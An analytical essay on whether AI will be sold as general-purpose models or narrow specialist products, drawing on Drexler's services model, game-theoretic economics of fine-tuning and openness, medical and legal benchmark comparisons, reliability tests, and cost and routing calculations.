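Drexler's report appeared in January 2019, the month before OpenAI published GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model. The main criticism of the report is that Drexler did not foresee that developers would soon train one large model on broad data and adapt it cheaply to each task.

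This undermines the economic case for building a separate system for every task. In the earlier break-even example, one general model with 1,000 adaptations cost a quarter as much as 1,000 separate models. If every task needs its own system, companies will automate the most profitable tasks first and the others gradually. With a general model, a developer must pay for the initial training before automating anything, but each task then costs very little to add, so many tasks become worth automating at about the same time. Few companies can afford the initial training, so makers of narrow products come to depend on a handful of suppliers, and a flaw in one supplier's model can appear in thousands of products.

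Drexler describes a Google translation network that handled 12 language pairs and came reasonably close to the best single-pair networks without being any larger. He also mentions fine-tuning a network built for a similar task. But he thought it would be surprising if one network design were best for playing Go, recognising faces and translating French, and he saw no compelling advantage in training a single system on very different tasks. That advantage turned out to be large, at least for work done in language. Ngo came closer to anticipating this in a passage that Hanson quotes, arguing that if many services need similar faculties, combining them would probably be more efficient.

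The reply is that a service can stay bounded whatever it is built from. Drexler had already argued that limiting a system's task doesn't require limiting its knowledge, using translation as an example. Air India's help desk is similar, since its model knows far more than the job requires. In his recent essay, Drexler goes further and says that systems with several components have become dominant and that developers now concentrate on coordinating them. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits Drexler with foreseeing that people would first meet powerful AI as many interacting services rather than as one independent agent. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells general-purpose models.

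However, a system with many components may use only a few models. According to Chen and Burch, Harvey makes between 30 and 1,500 model calls for each query, dividing legal work into smaller tasks such as finding cases and checking citations. Each call covers a narrow task, but the same general model could answer all of them.

Drexler's account of what customers pay for therefore holds up, as does most of the case for defining, pricing and auditing a service. The expectation that narrow products would run on separately built narrow models has mostly proved wrong, and some of the promised benefits depended on the models being separate. Drexler wanted independent systems to propose plans, criticise them and check the results. If the proposer and the critic are copies of one model with different instructions, they may miss the same mistakes.

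### Combining narrow services

In a comment on Shah's summary, Wei Dai asks why someone wouldn't combine narrow services into a general agent as soon as the services were good enough. Shah answers on Drexler's behalf that there would be little reason to, since the services could already do anything the agent could. Shah doesn't fully accept this answer, again because unified agents seem to work better.

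Even if the answer is right, it weakens the case that products themselves will be narrow. If a collection of services can do anything, some company will want to sell access to the whole collection. Drexler expects this, writing that a complete set of services would include one that coordinates the others behind a seamless interface. Belova and colleagues propose an orchestrator that does the same job, and they expect their specialists together to approach the breadth of artificial general intelligence. The customer would see a single horizontal product that accepts any request, even though its parts are narrow.

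These arguments therefore support narrow components more strongly than narrow products. An airline that only needs refunds handled has no reason to pay for the coordinator, but someone organising a conference may well have reason to.

Combining services also loses some of the practical advantages of keeping them narrow. Testing each service alone won't reveal what happens when one acts on another's mistake, and twenty services form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Drexler warns that connected services could begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and he sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. Combining services also makes it harder to say who is accountable. If the legal model and the biochemistry model each work properly but their combined advice about a drug is wrong, the customer will probably blame the company that runs the coordinator. That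 company then has to answer for nearly as wide a range of work as the maker of a general assistant.

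## The case that general models and narrow products grow together

Arguments for generality apply best to models, and arguments for narrow services to products. Supporters of a third view accept both. They expect models to become more general and many products to become more specialised, and they think each trend strengthens the other. A better model helps companies that build specialised products, and the fees those companies pay make it worthwhile to improve the model further.

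One reason to expect general models and narrow products to grow together is that specializing a general model is much easier than broadening a specialist one. Hasan and colleagues point out that firms can fit a general model to a field fairly easily, for instance with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Making a specialist model general usually means starting again from a broader model. A few firms can therefore pay for general models while many others build products for particular fields on top of them.

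### General-purpose technologies

*General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992; published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 1995) describes this kind of relationship. The paper lists three features of a general-purpose technology: many industries use it, it keeps improving, and its improvement makes the users' own inventions more productive. Users have to invent things too, because a transistor is of little use until somebody designs a radio or a hearing aid around it. Better transistors make it more profitable to design better hearing aids, and hearing aid sales make it more profitable to improve transistors.

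The same theory explains why such growth can be slow. The transistor maker bears the whole cost of an improvement but shares the benefit with every firm that uses transistors. A hearing-aid maker likewise ignores that its orders help pay for transistors that radio makers will use. Each therefore invests less than would be best for all of them together, and each may wait for the others to move first.

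*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares the light bulb with the electric dynamo to show how users' inventions can extend a technology's effect on productivity. The light bulb raised productivity as it spread, but its direct effect on growth ended once every workplace had one. The dynamo first saved energy by replacing the belts that carried power from a factory's steam engine to its machines. It also let owners lay out their factories differently, which brought further gains. It supplied general-purpose power to looms and lathes that remained specialised.

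Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI meets all three tests. *AI and the Economy* (2026) concludes the same about AI as a whole and suggests that the inventions AI makes possible may matter more than its direct effects. Baily and colleagues cite evidence of gains that was still mixed at the time. In one field study, customer-service staff became 14% more productive, but in a McKinsey survey, 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. The survey result could mean that firms had not yet reorganised their work around the technology, or that it was worth less to them than they had hoped.

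The theory is about invention by users, and those inventions don't have to be narrow. Baily and colleagues list office software among the products that followed the computer, and people in almost every industry use it. To explain why the products would be specialised, supporters of joint growth need to describe who adapts the technology and what they earn from it.

### A generalist and its specialists

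Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, offer such an account in the form of a game, meaning a mathematical description of how several parties act when each one's profit depends on the others' choices. The players are a "generalist", who builds a general-purpose model, and one or more "domain specialists", who adapt it to their fields. The game has three steps:

1. The players agree on the share of revenue, d, that goes to the generalist. The specialist keeps the rest, 1 − d.
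2. The generalist decides how good to make the general model, or base, and pays for it.
3. Each specialist decides whether to use the base and how much to improve it for its own field.

Each player pays its own costs but receives only part of the revenue, so the share they agree on determines how hard each works.

A simple case can be solved by hand. Suppose each unit of performance earns 1 in every field. A base of performance b costs the generalist b², and a specialist who adds x to it pays x². Squared costs mean that each further improvement costs more than the last. The specialist works out its best choice first, taking the base as given. A little more x earns it 1 − d per unit and costs 2x per unit, so it stops at

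x = (1 − d) / 2.

A better base earns the generalist d per unit in each of n fields, or nd altogether, and costs 2b per unit. The generalist therefore stops at

b = nd / 2.

If they split the revenue equally, so that d = 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Fields | Base | Specialist's addition | Final performance | Profit of each specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
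| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.25 | 2.75 | 1.31 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 0.25 | 5.25 | 2.56 |

With ten fields, the generalist builds a base ten times as good as with one, even though it takes no larger share of any field's revenue. Each specialist does the same amount of work but earns seven times as much. In the earlier break-even formula, more uses only helped cover a fixed training cost, but here they also make it worthwhile to spend more on training.

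A better base can also draw firms into new fields. Suppose a firm must spend 2 to certify a medical product before selling it. With ten fields in all, the product would earn only 1.31, so the firm stays out. Once 15 other fields use the base, the product would earn 2.06, so the firm enters. Its revenue then leads the generalist to improve the base by another 0.25, which benefits all the other fields and may make one more field profitable.

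Laufer and colleagues call a specialist like the medical firm an "abstainer" while it stays out. A "contributor" improves the base before selling it, and a "free-rider" sells it unchanged. A specialist's choice depends largely on whether it could cover its costs by selling the base unchanged and whether a first small improvement would earn more than it cost. If both are true, the specialist contributes. If it could cover its costs but the improvement wouldn't pay, it free-rides. If neither is true, it abstains. If the improvement would pay but the unchanged base would sell at a loss, the specialist enters only if some larger amount of work would make the product profitable.

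Chen and Burch counted 73 tools for chatting with PDF files, many of which were probably close to free-riding. A product can be narrow without much specialist work behind it, so there is less specialisation than the number of narrow products on sale suggests.

### Who gets the revenue

Once several fields share a base, an equal split doesn't maximise the group's combined profit. Laufer and colleagues derive the generalist's share that does. When all the players have equal costs, as in the worked case, that share is n / (n + 1) for n fields, or half with one field and about 91% with ten. The generalist should get more as the number of fields grows because an improvement to the base earns money in all of them, while a specialist's improvement earns money in only one.

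With ten fields, raising the base's share from 50% to 91% increases combined profit from 20.6 to 25.2 and improves the base from 2.50 to 4.55. But each specialist's addition falls from 0.25 to 0.05, and its profit falls from 1.31 to 0.42. Having more fields justifies a better base, but it also makes it efficient for specialists to do less of the work. This weakens the case that the two layers strengthen each other.

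Specialists have two protections in the game. They can refuse a bad deal, which leaves the generalist with no revenue from their fields, and they may be able to improve the product much more cheaply than the generalist could. If there is only one field and the specialist's costs are half the generalist's, a generalist who could dictate the terms would still leave the specialist a third of the revenue, because the specialist's work would earn the generalist more than it gave up. The cost advantage protects specialists less as the number of fields grows. With ten fields, a generalist who could dictate one share for everyone would take all the revenue unless the specialists' costs were, on average, less than about a tenth of its own.

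Real specialists can have a third protection, a choice of suppliers. The game has only one generalist, but Harvey buys models from three competing developers and can move its work among them.

### How much developers help specialists

A developer also chooses how open to make its model, meaning how much of it other firms may inspect, change and reuse. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) adds this choice to the game. A regulator first announces how open a model must be to count as open-source and what the penalty is for falling short. The generalist and the specialist then bargain over revenue, the generalist chooses how open to make its existing base model, and the specialist improves it. Openness makes the specialist's improvements cheaper, but it also prevents the generalist from charging for much of the model's use, so the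 generalist relies more on gains in reputation.

Whether the generalist opens its base model depends on how good the model already is. If the model is weak, the generalist often gains by partly opening it, because the specialist's work makes up for the weakness. The generalist tends to keep a strong model closed, because it earns plenty from subscriptions and licences without outside improvements. The effect of regulation also depends on the model's strength. A moderate rule can leave both players better off if the model is weak. When the model is strong, a rule can improve the final product, but the specialist gains at the generalist's expense. If the rule is too strict, the generalist pays the penalty and keeps the model closed, or withdraws it altogether.

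This suggests that specialists may matter less to developers as models improve. But Qiu and colleagues assume that a specialist can do almost nothing with a closed model, and Air India and Harvey both build on closed models using instructions, documents and connected tools. The result therefore applies better to specialists who need to retrain a model than to specialist products in general.

Competition between developers complicates the choice further. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-period game. In the first period, an established developer sets a fee and a level of openness, and a "deployer" adapts the model into a product. In the second, a rival developer appears and the deployer chooses between the two models. By then the deployer has learned to work with the established developer's model, which makes it easier to keep using that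 model. But anything the established developer has published, such as tools and configurations, may also help the deployer adapt the rival's model.

In one of their examples, the deployer earns 5 in revenue per unit of use, and the developer can charge the deployer either 2.50 or 0.50 per unit. Their formulas give these results for three strengths of learning.

| Strength of learning | First-period fee | Openness (at most 1.5) | Deployer's work on the product | Deployer's later choice |
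|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 3.13 | Switches |
| 0.20 | 2.50 | 0.33 | 1.67 | Stays |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.29 | 5.14 | Stays |

When learning is weak, the developer gives up on keeping the deployer and earns what it can now, partly by helping the deployer adapt the model. When learning is stronger, the developer withholds information to make switching harder, and the deployer puts only about half as much work into its product. When learning is stronger still, the developer cuts its fee, because heavy use now will keep the deployer from leaving later. Developers therefore don't always gain by supporting specialists, since in the middle case the developer earns more by holding the deployer's product back.

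Xu and colleagues cite an August 2026 Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Qwen, the model family that Alibaba releases for others to modify. But publishing a derivative takes little effort, and the count doesn't show how many of these models anyone uses or pays for.

### Competition among specialists

How much work specialists put into their products also depends on competition between them. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models two specialist firms that use the same provider's model, with Harvey and Thomson Reuters as the example. The provider sets one price for fine-tuning and another for each use of the fine-tuned model. The firms then choose how much of their own data to train on, and then set their own prices. Each product's quality is the base model's quality plus an amount that depends on that data.

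Preparing that data can be a large part of the work. Qian and colleagues report that Thomson Reuters spent 4,000 hours refining 30,000 legal questions for fine-tuning, or about eight minutes per question. A developer doing the same would need to find its own lawyers.

With the provider's fees held fixed, if customers become more sensitive to price, both firms cut their prices, earn less from each improvement and use less data. If customers become more sensitive to quality, they use more data and can charge more. Deep specialisation is therefore more likely where buyers can tell a good product from a bad one. A law firm, for example, can probably judge a legal tool better than someone who has never needed a lawyer.

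Better products don't necessarily increase the specialists' profits. In this game, stronger competition on quality always benefits customers and the provider but reduces the specialists' profits. Cheaper computing also benefits customers and the provider but can leave the specialists worse off. General models and narrow products could both improve for years while most of the money went to the model developers.

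### Whether the two layers will last

In the worked case, a specialist adds 0.25 whether the base is at 0.25 or 5.00. Its share of the product's performance falls from half with one field to about 5% with twenty, but its work never becomes worthless, because the case assumes, as several of these games do, that the specialist's improvement is simply added to the base. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg make an assumption more favourable to specialists, that a better base makes their work more productive. A better base could also do the specialist's work for it. The worked case also leaves out the possibility that the generalist will enter the niches and sell its own legal or medical product.

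The main objection to the layered view is that it may describe only a passing stage. Suppose airline customers gain nothing from a refund service once its performance reaches 3, because it then handles every refund correctly. Drug researchers still want something better, and their demand pays for a base model that reaches 5. The refund specialist can no longer improve on the base model. If most fields have such a limit, general models will pass those limits one by one, and specialists will be left reselling a model that their customers could use directly.

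The history of electricity only partly supports the idea that general models and narrow products grow together. A dynamo could power a loom but couldn't design one, so loom makers were still needed. A general-purpose model, however, can write much of the code, instructions and tests for a specialist product. That may let many more people build specialist products, or it may let customers do without them.

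Supporters of the layered view can reply that specialists provide things that better models would not replace. An airline's help desk needs access to the airline's bookings and permission to issue refunds, and a law firm wants a supplier that will take responsibility for mistakes. These needs keep a product narrow even when nobody has to adapt the model to the field.

The layered view can also hold when a developer takes over a specialist's business, since the developer may keep selling a narrow product built on its general model. Xu and colleagues find that merging a developer with a deployer helps customers when learning is strong and can harm them when it is weak. The merged firm no longer charges itself a fee, so it puts more work into adapting the product, but it also gives up the chance to switch to a rival's model that might be easier to adapt.

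Testers could distinguish these possibilities by repeating a comparison each time a developer releases a better general model. They would give the same tasks from one field to a specialist product and to a general assistant with the same documents and tools. They would also need to record what customers pay for the specialist product beyond the cost of running the model. If the layers grow together, specialist products should keep a lead, perhaps on harder tasks than before, and customers should keep paying for them. If the layers are a passing stage, the lead should shrink with each release and customers should move the work to the general assistant. Drexler's original expectation would gain support if the leading specialist products came to run on separately trained narrow models.

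Neither sales figures nor test scores alone would settle the matter. Customers may stay with a specialist for years after its lead has gone, out of habit or because of a long contract. A specialist product with no lead on the tests may also still be worth buying if its maker accepts responsibility for errors, and in that case the market would still be rewarding narrow scope.

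## Are specialised systems better or cheaper than general ones?

A specialist product can win customers by doing a job better than a general assistant, or by doing it as well for less money. Whether it manages either depends partly on how its maker specialised it. There are three common ways:

- A field-trained model learns mostly from one field's texts, such as hospital notes or company filings.
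- A fine-tuned model is a general-purpose model with further training in the field.
- An equipped model is a general-purpose model with the field's documents, search tools and instructions added around it. Its own training doesn't change.

A result about one kind of specialisation doesn't settle the question for the others, though people often cite it as if it did. If a general model reads medical notes better than a model trained for medicine, a hospital still doesn't know whether the general model would do even better if it were given the hospital's guidelines.

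### Extra training in one field

Models trained for a particular field looked strong in early 2023. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that models trained on clinical notes did substantially better than general models that were only given a prompt. The clinical models had just 345 million parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. Bloomberg tried the same idea on a larger scale that year with BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model trained on a roughly even mix of financial documents and general text. But GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier, later beat BloombergGPT on several financial tests without special training in finance.

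Fine-tuning is cheaper, but its results are mixed. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests, compares medical models with the general models they were built from. One fine-tuned model outperformed its base model on most of the datasets. A newer general model, Qwen3 30B, narrowly beat the fine-tuned model on one group of tests (0.559 to 0.552) but still trailed it on open-ended questions (0.413 to 0.476). A specialised model's lead can therefore disappear when a newer general model is released.

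In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, most medical models did no better than several general ones. The exception was Google's MedGemma-27B, which often came second. The paper warns that this doesn't show that fine-tuning fails, because the medical and general models also differed in age and scale. A fair test would compare the same model before and after fine-tuning.

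The clearest gains from specialisation come on repetitive tasks with local rules. In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, a model with 0.1 billion parameters sorted patients' requests better than both a general model with 7 billion and a medical model, HuatuoGPT-II. Only the small model had been trained on the hospital's own data. HuatuoGPT-II can explain how the diabetes drug metformin works, but the task was to apply one hospital's administrative categories.

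A stronger baseline would have been the general model with those categories and some examples already sorted into them in its prompt. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes a similar method, Medprompt, which picks worked examples to suit each question, has the model reason step by step, and combines its answers from several attempts with the answer choices in different orders. With Medprompt, a general model matched or beat medically fine-tuned models on standard tests without any fine-tuning of its own.

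### Clinical tools against general assistants

Medicine has the most direct comparisons between products. OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI answer doctors' questions using the medical literature. Both rely heavily on retrieval, which means finding relevant documents and giving them to the model along with the question. Outsiders don't know exactly how either product is built, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of any one kind of specialisation.

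Specialist tools did much better than general models on clinical questions in 2024. *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024) reports that general models gave relevant, evidence-based answers to between 2% and 10% of questions. Of the specialist tools, OpenEvidence did so for 24%, and ChatRWD, an agent that runs new comparative studies on demand, did so for 58%. The reviewers could tell which system had written each answer.

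By late 2025 general models had overtaken specialised clinical tools, at least on standard tests. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared them on 500 questions from MedQA, which resembles the US medical licensing exam, and 500 prompts from HealthBench, which scores answers against criteria that doctors agreed on.

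| System | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.4% | 87.7% |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 75.2% |

The gap on HealthBench is large, but on MedQA the difference between the general models as a group and the clinical tools was not statistically significant. The general models may also have seen some of the questions in training, and the grader was another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1.

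The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 with newer models. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that peer reviewers had raised the problem of leaked questions, so the researchers added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three doctors from a pool of 12 rated each answer without knowing its source, and the general models again scored higher. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and alleged that the researchers had wanted its technology for a competing product. The researchers stood by the study and said they had made the required disclosures. UpToDate objected that nobody could reproduce the test, since the researchers had published only samples of the 100 questions.

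Later that month, a larger study had the opposite result. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare pairs of anonymous answers to 620 real questions in their own specialties. OpenEvidence ranked first on accuracy, usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. On accuracy, the share of comparisons it won was 25 percentage points higher than the share it lost. That difference was about −2 points for both Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and −21 for GPT-5.5.

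OpenEvidence ran the survey for this study and supplied the questions, which doctors had chosen to put to OpenEvidence rather than to a general assistant. It emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 1.2% completed the evaluation. Every system came out ahead on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two, and GPT-5.5 usually gave the shorter answer.

The choice of questions can't fully explain the disagreement, because Feng and colleagues also tested 187 HealthBench questions and OpenEvidence still led by 14 points on accuracy. The use of AI graders doesn't explain it either. When they had general models judge the same pairs of answers, the models' choices of the best system mostly matched the doctors' choices. The remaining explanations are the grading method and changes to the products. Grading against criteria fixed in advance may reward different things from a doctor's direct comparison,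 and the products had changed in the nine months between the two tests of OpenEvidence.

A test from November 2026 suggests that "medical" is too broad a category for a single verdict on whether specialised systems are better. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) scored ten systems on 1,536 Chinese-language items. All ten earned at least 97.5% of the points for recalling guidelines, so recall no longer separates them. On laboratory reports that didn't state the patient's problem, OpenEvidence led with 45%, ahead of Baichuan-M4, another medical system, with 37%, and the best general model, Kimi-K3, with 35%. On cases that did state the question, Baichuan-M4 led with 66% and OpenEvidence came seventh with 36%. Zhao and colleagues draw no conclusion about medical systems as a class.

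A hospital choosing between these products would learn more by testing them on a few hundred of its own doctors' questions than from any published ranking. None of the studies measured whether the products improved patients' health.

### Law and finance

Lawyers have less evidence to go on. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) counts more than four hundred court cases worldwide in which somebody relied on citations or statutes that an AI tool had made up. Most of the reported incidents involved consumer chatbots rather than legal research platforms. This favours the specialist products, but the count doesn't account for how many people use each kind of tool. Many more people use consumer chatbots, including people representing themselves who have no way to look up a case. A professional with a research platform is also more likely to catch an invented citation before a judge does.

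*Silicon Formalism* (2026) describes an experiment in which upper-level law students drafted and analysed letters and complaints with two kinds of help: tools that retrieve legal sources, and general models that reason at length. Productivity rose by about 30% to more than 100%, depending on the task. Both approaches seem to have helped, but the range covers the two together, so a law firm can't use it to decide which to buy.

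The most relevant recent test in finance is *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), which compared specialised AI agents with a single agent that had every tool. It used 50 research questions about company filings, 30 for training and 20 for testing. Each specialist could use only one of four tools, such as a search of official filings or a web search. After training, the specialists together answered 60% of the test questions (12 of 20), and the single agent answered 45% (9 of 20). Averaged over repeated runs, the specialists' score was 52.5%, a lead of one or two questions.

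### A simulated market of specialists

Qi and colleagues coordinated the specialists through an artificial market. All the agents run on the same general-purpose model, which doesn't change during the experiment, and they differ only in their instructions and tools. The market works as follows:

1. At each step of a task, every agent judges whether it can help.
2. Those that can help enter an auction with a fixed bid, and the highest bidder acts.
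3. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and keeps any reward that its own action earns.
4. Between tasks, agents pay rent. Bankrupt agents leave, and new agents with revised instructions replace them. Rich agents also produce slightly altered copies of themselves.

If one agent finds the right filing and another bids 3 for the chance to read it, the first earns 3 even though it never answers the question. Agents are therefore rewarded for useful early steps without a manager to assign credit.

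The researchers then added a generalist that could use all four tools, to see whether it would take over. The number of generalists rose briefly around the eleventh and twelfth training tasks and then fell back to one, while two groups of search specialists grew to between five and eight agents each. Qi and colleagues attribute this to how the agents' instructions evolved. The filings specialist's instructions came to include checking the exact company, document type and fiscal year. The generalist's instructions accumulated cautions about everything, which made it safer but seldom the best choice for any one step.

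Other results from the same experiments are less favourable to specialisation. On mathematics problems with one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, the specialists averaged 43.9%, below the 51.9% of a single unrestricted agent, and beat it only in their best run (57.0%). On scientific questions, the reasoning agent became broader as it gradually learned to check its own work, so the market called less often on the agent whose only job was checking. One early success took ten steps and five roles, and a later one took three steps and three roles.

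The simulation is weak evidence about which companies will survive. It has no customers who prefer one supplier to four, and no contracts to negotiate. Nobody in this market had to pay for training, so the generalist gained nothing from spreading that cost over many uses. The rules also guarantee that a new agent wins the first auction it enters, whereas real start-ups have no guaranteed first customer. The experiment is better evidence about how to organise the inside of a product. One general model may do better at some jobs when a company divides the work among narrow sets of instructions. Like Drexler's argument, this supports narrow components more than narrow products.

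### Right once and right every time

Average scores don't show whether a system gets the same task right every time, which matters to a company automating a job. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. Under the strictest measure, a model passes a family only if it answers every variant correctly in all four attempts.

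| Model | Right on one try | Right all sixteen times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The best five models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on the strict measure. The last three models in the table are small and cheap, and their scores drop much further. Some drop is inevitable because one mistake in sixteen counts as failure. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, it would pass only about 70% of families (0.978^16). It passes 92% because its errors cluster on a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong.

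The test makes models look worse than they would in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed and gave the models no tools or standing instructions. People working without calculators or other aids got 91% right on a single try at one version of each question, but nobody checked whether they could do it sixteen times.

Narrowing a product closes part of the gap if it removes the kind of work the model does badly. Visual mistakes accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The nine best models passed 83% to 97% of the text-only families and 64% to 89% of those with pictures. A help desk that accepts only typed messages avoids this weakness, but a product that only reads charts does not, even though it is just as narrow.

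Narrowing a system's topic helps less with variation within a task. When one of the twelve best models failed anywhere in a family of four question variants, it mostly had trouble with exactly one and solved the other three every time. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. A refund desk faces this problem no matter how few subjects it covers, because thousands of customers will describe the same missed connection in different words. Models also sometimes overlooked a changed detail and answered the familiar version of a question, so the assistant of an airline with an unusual refund rule might apply the usual one.

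A narrow product is easier to test, so its maker can find and fix more of these failures. The maker can also have ordinary software do the arithmetic. These measures should raise reliability, but Kelly and colleagues didn't test products that use them, so the size of the gain is unknown. Narrow training alone may not be enough, since some narrow skills depend on broad training.

### What a small model saves

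The argument for specialised systems is often about cost. Belcak and colleagues, researchers at the chip maker Nvidia, make this argument in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025). Most of the requests an AI agent sends to its model are repetitive and narrow, such as pulling a date from an email or filling in a form. They propose recording these requests, sorting them into groups, and fine-tuning a small model for each group. They estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters costs between a tenth and a thirtieth as much to run as one with 70 to 175 billion. Nvidia sells chips for models of every size, so it stands to gain if cheaper requests lead companies to automate more work.

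Medical imaging provides some evidence in favour of specialised systems. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that the small, fine-tuned MedGemma models beat much larger general models on medical images, and that the 4-billion-parameter version needed about one five-hundredth as much computing as the most expensive rival. But larger models often did better overall.

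However, a small model isn't always cheaper per request, because models can use very different amounts of text to reason before answering. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 at its highest setting generated an average of 13,351 tokens of reasoning per question, while the larger Claude Fable 5.2 generated 2,951. On those questions, Haiku's reasoning would cost less only if its price per token were below about 22% of Fable's. Gemini 4 Neon did equally well after the researchers turned its reasoning down from about 9,900 tokens to 800, a bigger saving than many companies could get by training their own model. But GPT-6.2 Astra's strict score fell from 92% to 74% when they turned down its reasoning.

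Whether to build a specialised model is then a matter of volume. Suppose a general model costs 2 cents a request, which is what 2,000 tokens cost at OpenAI's September 2024 price for GPT-4o. A specialised model costs 0.2 cents a request and $200,000 to build. It saves $0.018 each time, so it pays for itself after

$200,000 / $0.018 ≈ 11.1 million requests.

This takes about nine months at 40,000 requests a day, the volume Air India's help desk handles. A firm with 2,000 requests a day would need 15 years.

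Mistakes can cancel the saving. If each extra failure costs $2 in staff time to fix, the specialised model loses its cost advantage once it fails on 0.9% more requests than the general one. If it fails less often than the general one, it may be worth building even if it is no cheaper to run.

The calculation also assumes that the general model's price and quality stay the same, which they seldom do for long. If its price halves on the first day, the saving falls to 0.8 cents per request and the break-even point rises to 25 million requests. If the price halves after 5 million requests, the company has recovered $90,000 and needs another 13.75 million requests to recover the rest. A new general model can also be so much better that the specialised one is not worth using at any price. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.2, the share of question families that the model got right all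 sixteen times rose from 50% to 74%. A company considering a specialised model should therefore ask whether the model would earn back its cost before the next one or two general models arrive.

### Routing between models

A company doesn't have to send every request to the same model. It can try a cheap model first and pass only the hard cases to an expensive one, a practice known as routing. Suppose a small general model costs 0.2 cents and the product passes one request in five to the 2-cent model. The average cost is

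0.2 + (0.2 × 2) = 0.6 cents.

The company gets most of the saving without training anything, and this makes a specialised model much harder to justify.

| What the specialised model replaces | Saving per request | Requests to recover $200,000 | Time at 40,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model at 2 cents | 1.8 cents | 11.1 million | 9 months |
| General model at 1 cent | 0.8 cents | 25 million | 21 months |
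| Routing at 0.6 cents | 0.4 cents | 50 million | 41 months |

Routing also weakens the link between low cost and narrow scope. A broad assistant that sends simple questions to a cheap model can cost little more to run than a specialist product on the same questions. The orchestrator that Belova and colleagues propose would also route questions to different models, but by subject instead of difficulty.

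Some doctors already choose between specialised and general systems themselves, depending on the question. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model.

Rodman can tell which cases are tricky. This is harder for software, because a cheap model's wrong answers often contain no sign that they are wrong. Kelly and colleagues found expressions of doubt or alternatives in 39% of failed answers from Anthropic's models, 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. A router that relied on such signs would miss most of the cheap model's mistakes.

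A narrow product can use a better signal to decide when a request needs a stronger model. For example, a refund service can check the proposed amount against the booking and the fare rules before paying it, and pass the request to a stronger model if they don't match. A general assistant has no comparable check for most requests.

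## What companies and consumers buy

Buyers care about accuracy and running costs, but these explain few of the sales that fall through. In *Harnessing Enterprise Value*, Fu, McIlwain and Ramaswami (2026) asked 150 senior managers at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million why trials of AI products had not led to full contracts. Each could give up to three reasons. Trouble connecting the product to other systems was mentioned by 55%, and security, privacy or compliance by 52%, but only 27% said that a product hadn't worked as promised. A product's scope affects how many systems it has to connect to and how much data it can expose, so the buying process may favour broad or narrow products regardless of their test scores.

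### How a large company buys AI

An airline might consider both a refund assistant for its help desk and a general assistant for all its staff. Fu and colleagues' results help show where each would be easier to sell, although they didn't ask about broad and narrow products separately.

Before a company buys an AI product, someone has to identify a use and fund it. A functional lead, such as the head of customer service, made the decision at 48% of the companies, and the central IT department did at 37%. The head of customer service has little reason to pay for a product that does more than handle refunds. Central IT buys for the whole company, so it can more easily justify a product with many uses.

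The airline's security and legal staff then check where the seller stores data, who can see it and whether the seller may train models on it. Managers in the survey ranked security and compliance as their most important criterion. A general product has an advantage at this step because much of the work concerns the seller rather than the use. Suppose that checking a seller takes 30 hours and checking each use takes another 10. Checking five narrow products from five sellers takes 5 × (30 + 10) = 200 hours, while checking one general product for the same five uses takes 30 + (5 × 10) = 80. If the airline has only one use in mind, either kind of product takes 40. Reviewers can't check uses that nobody has thought of yet, so a cautious airline might approve the general assistant for five named uses and review a sixth when someone asks for it.

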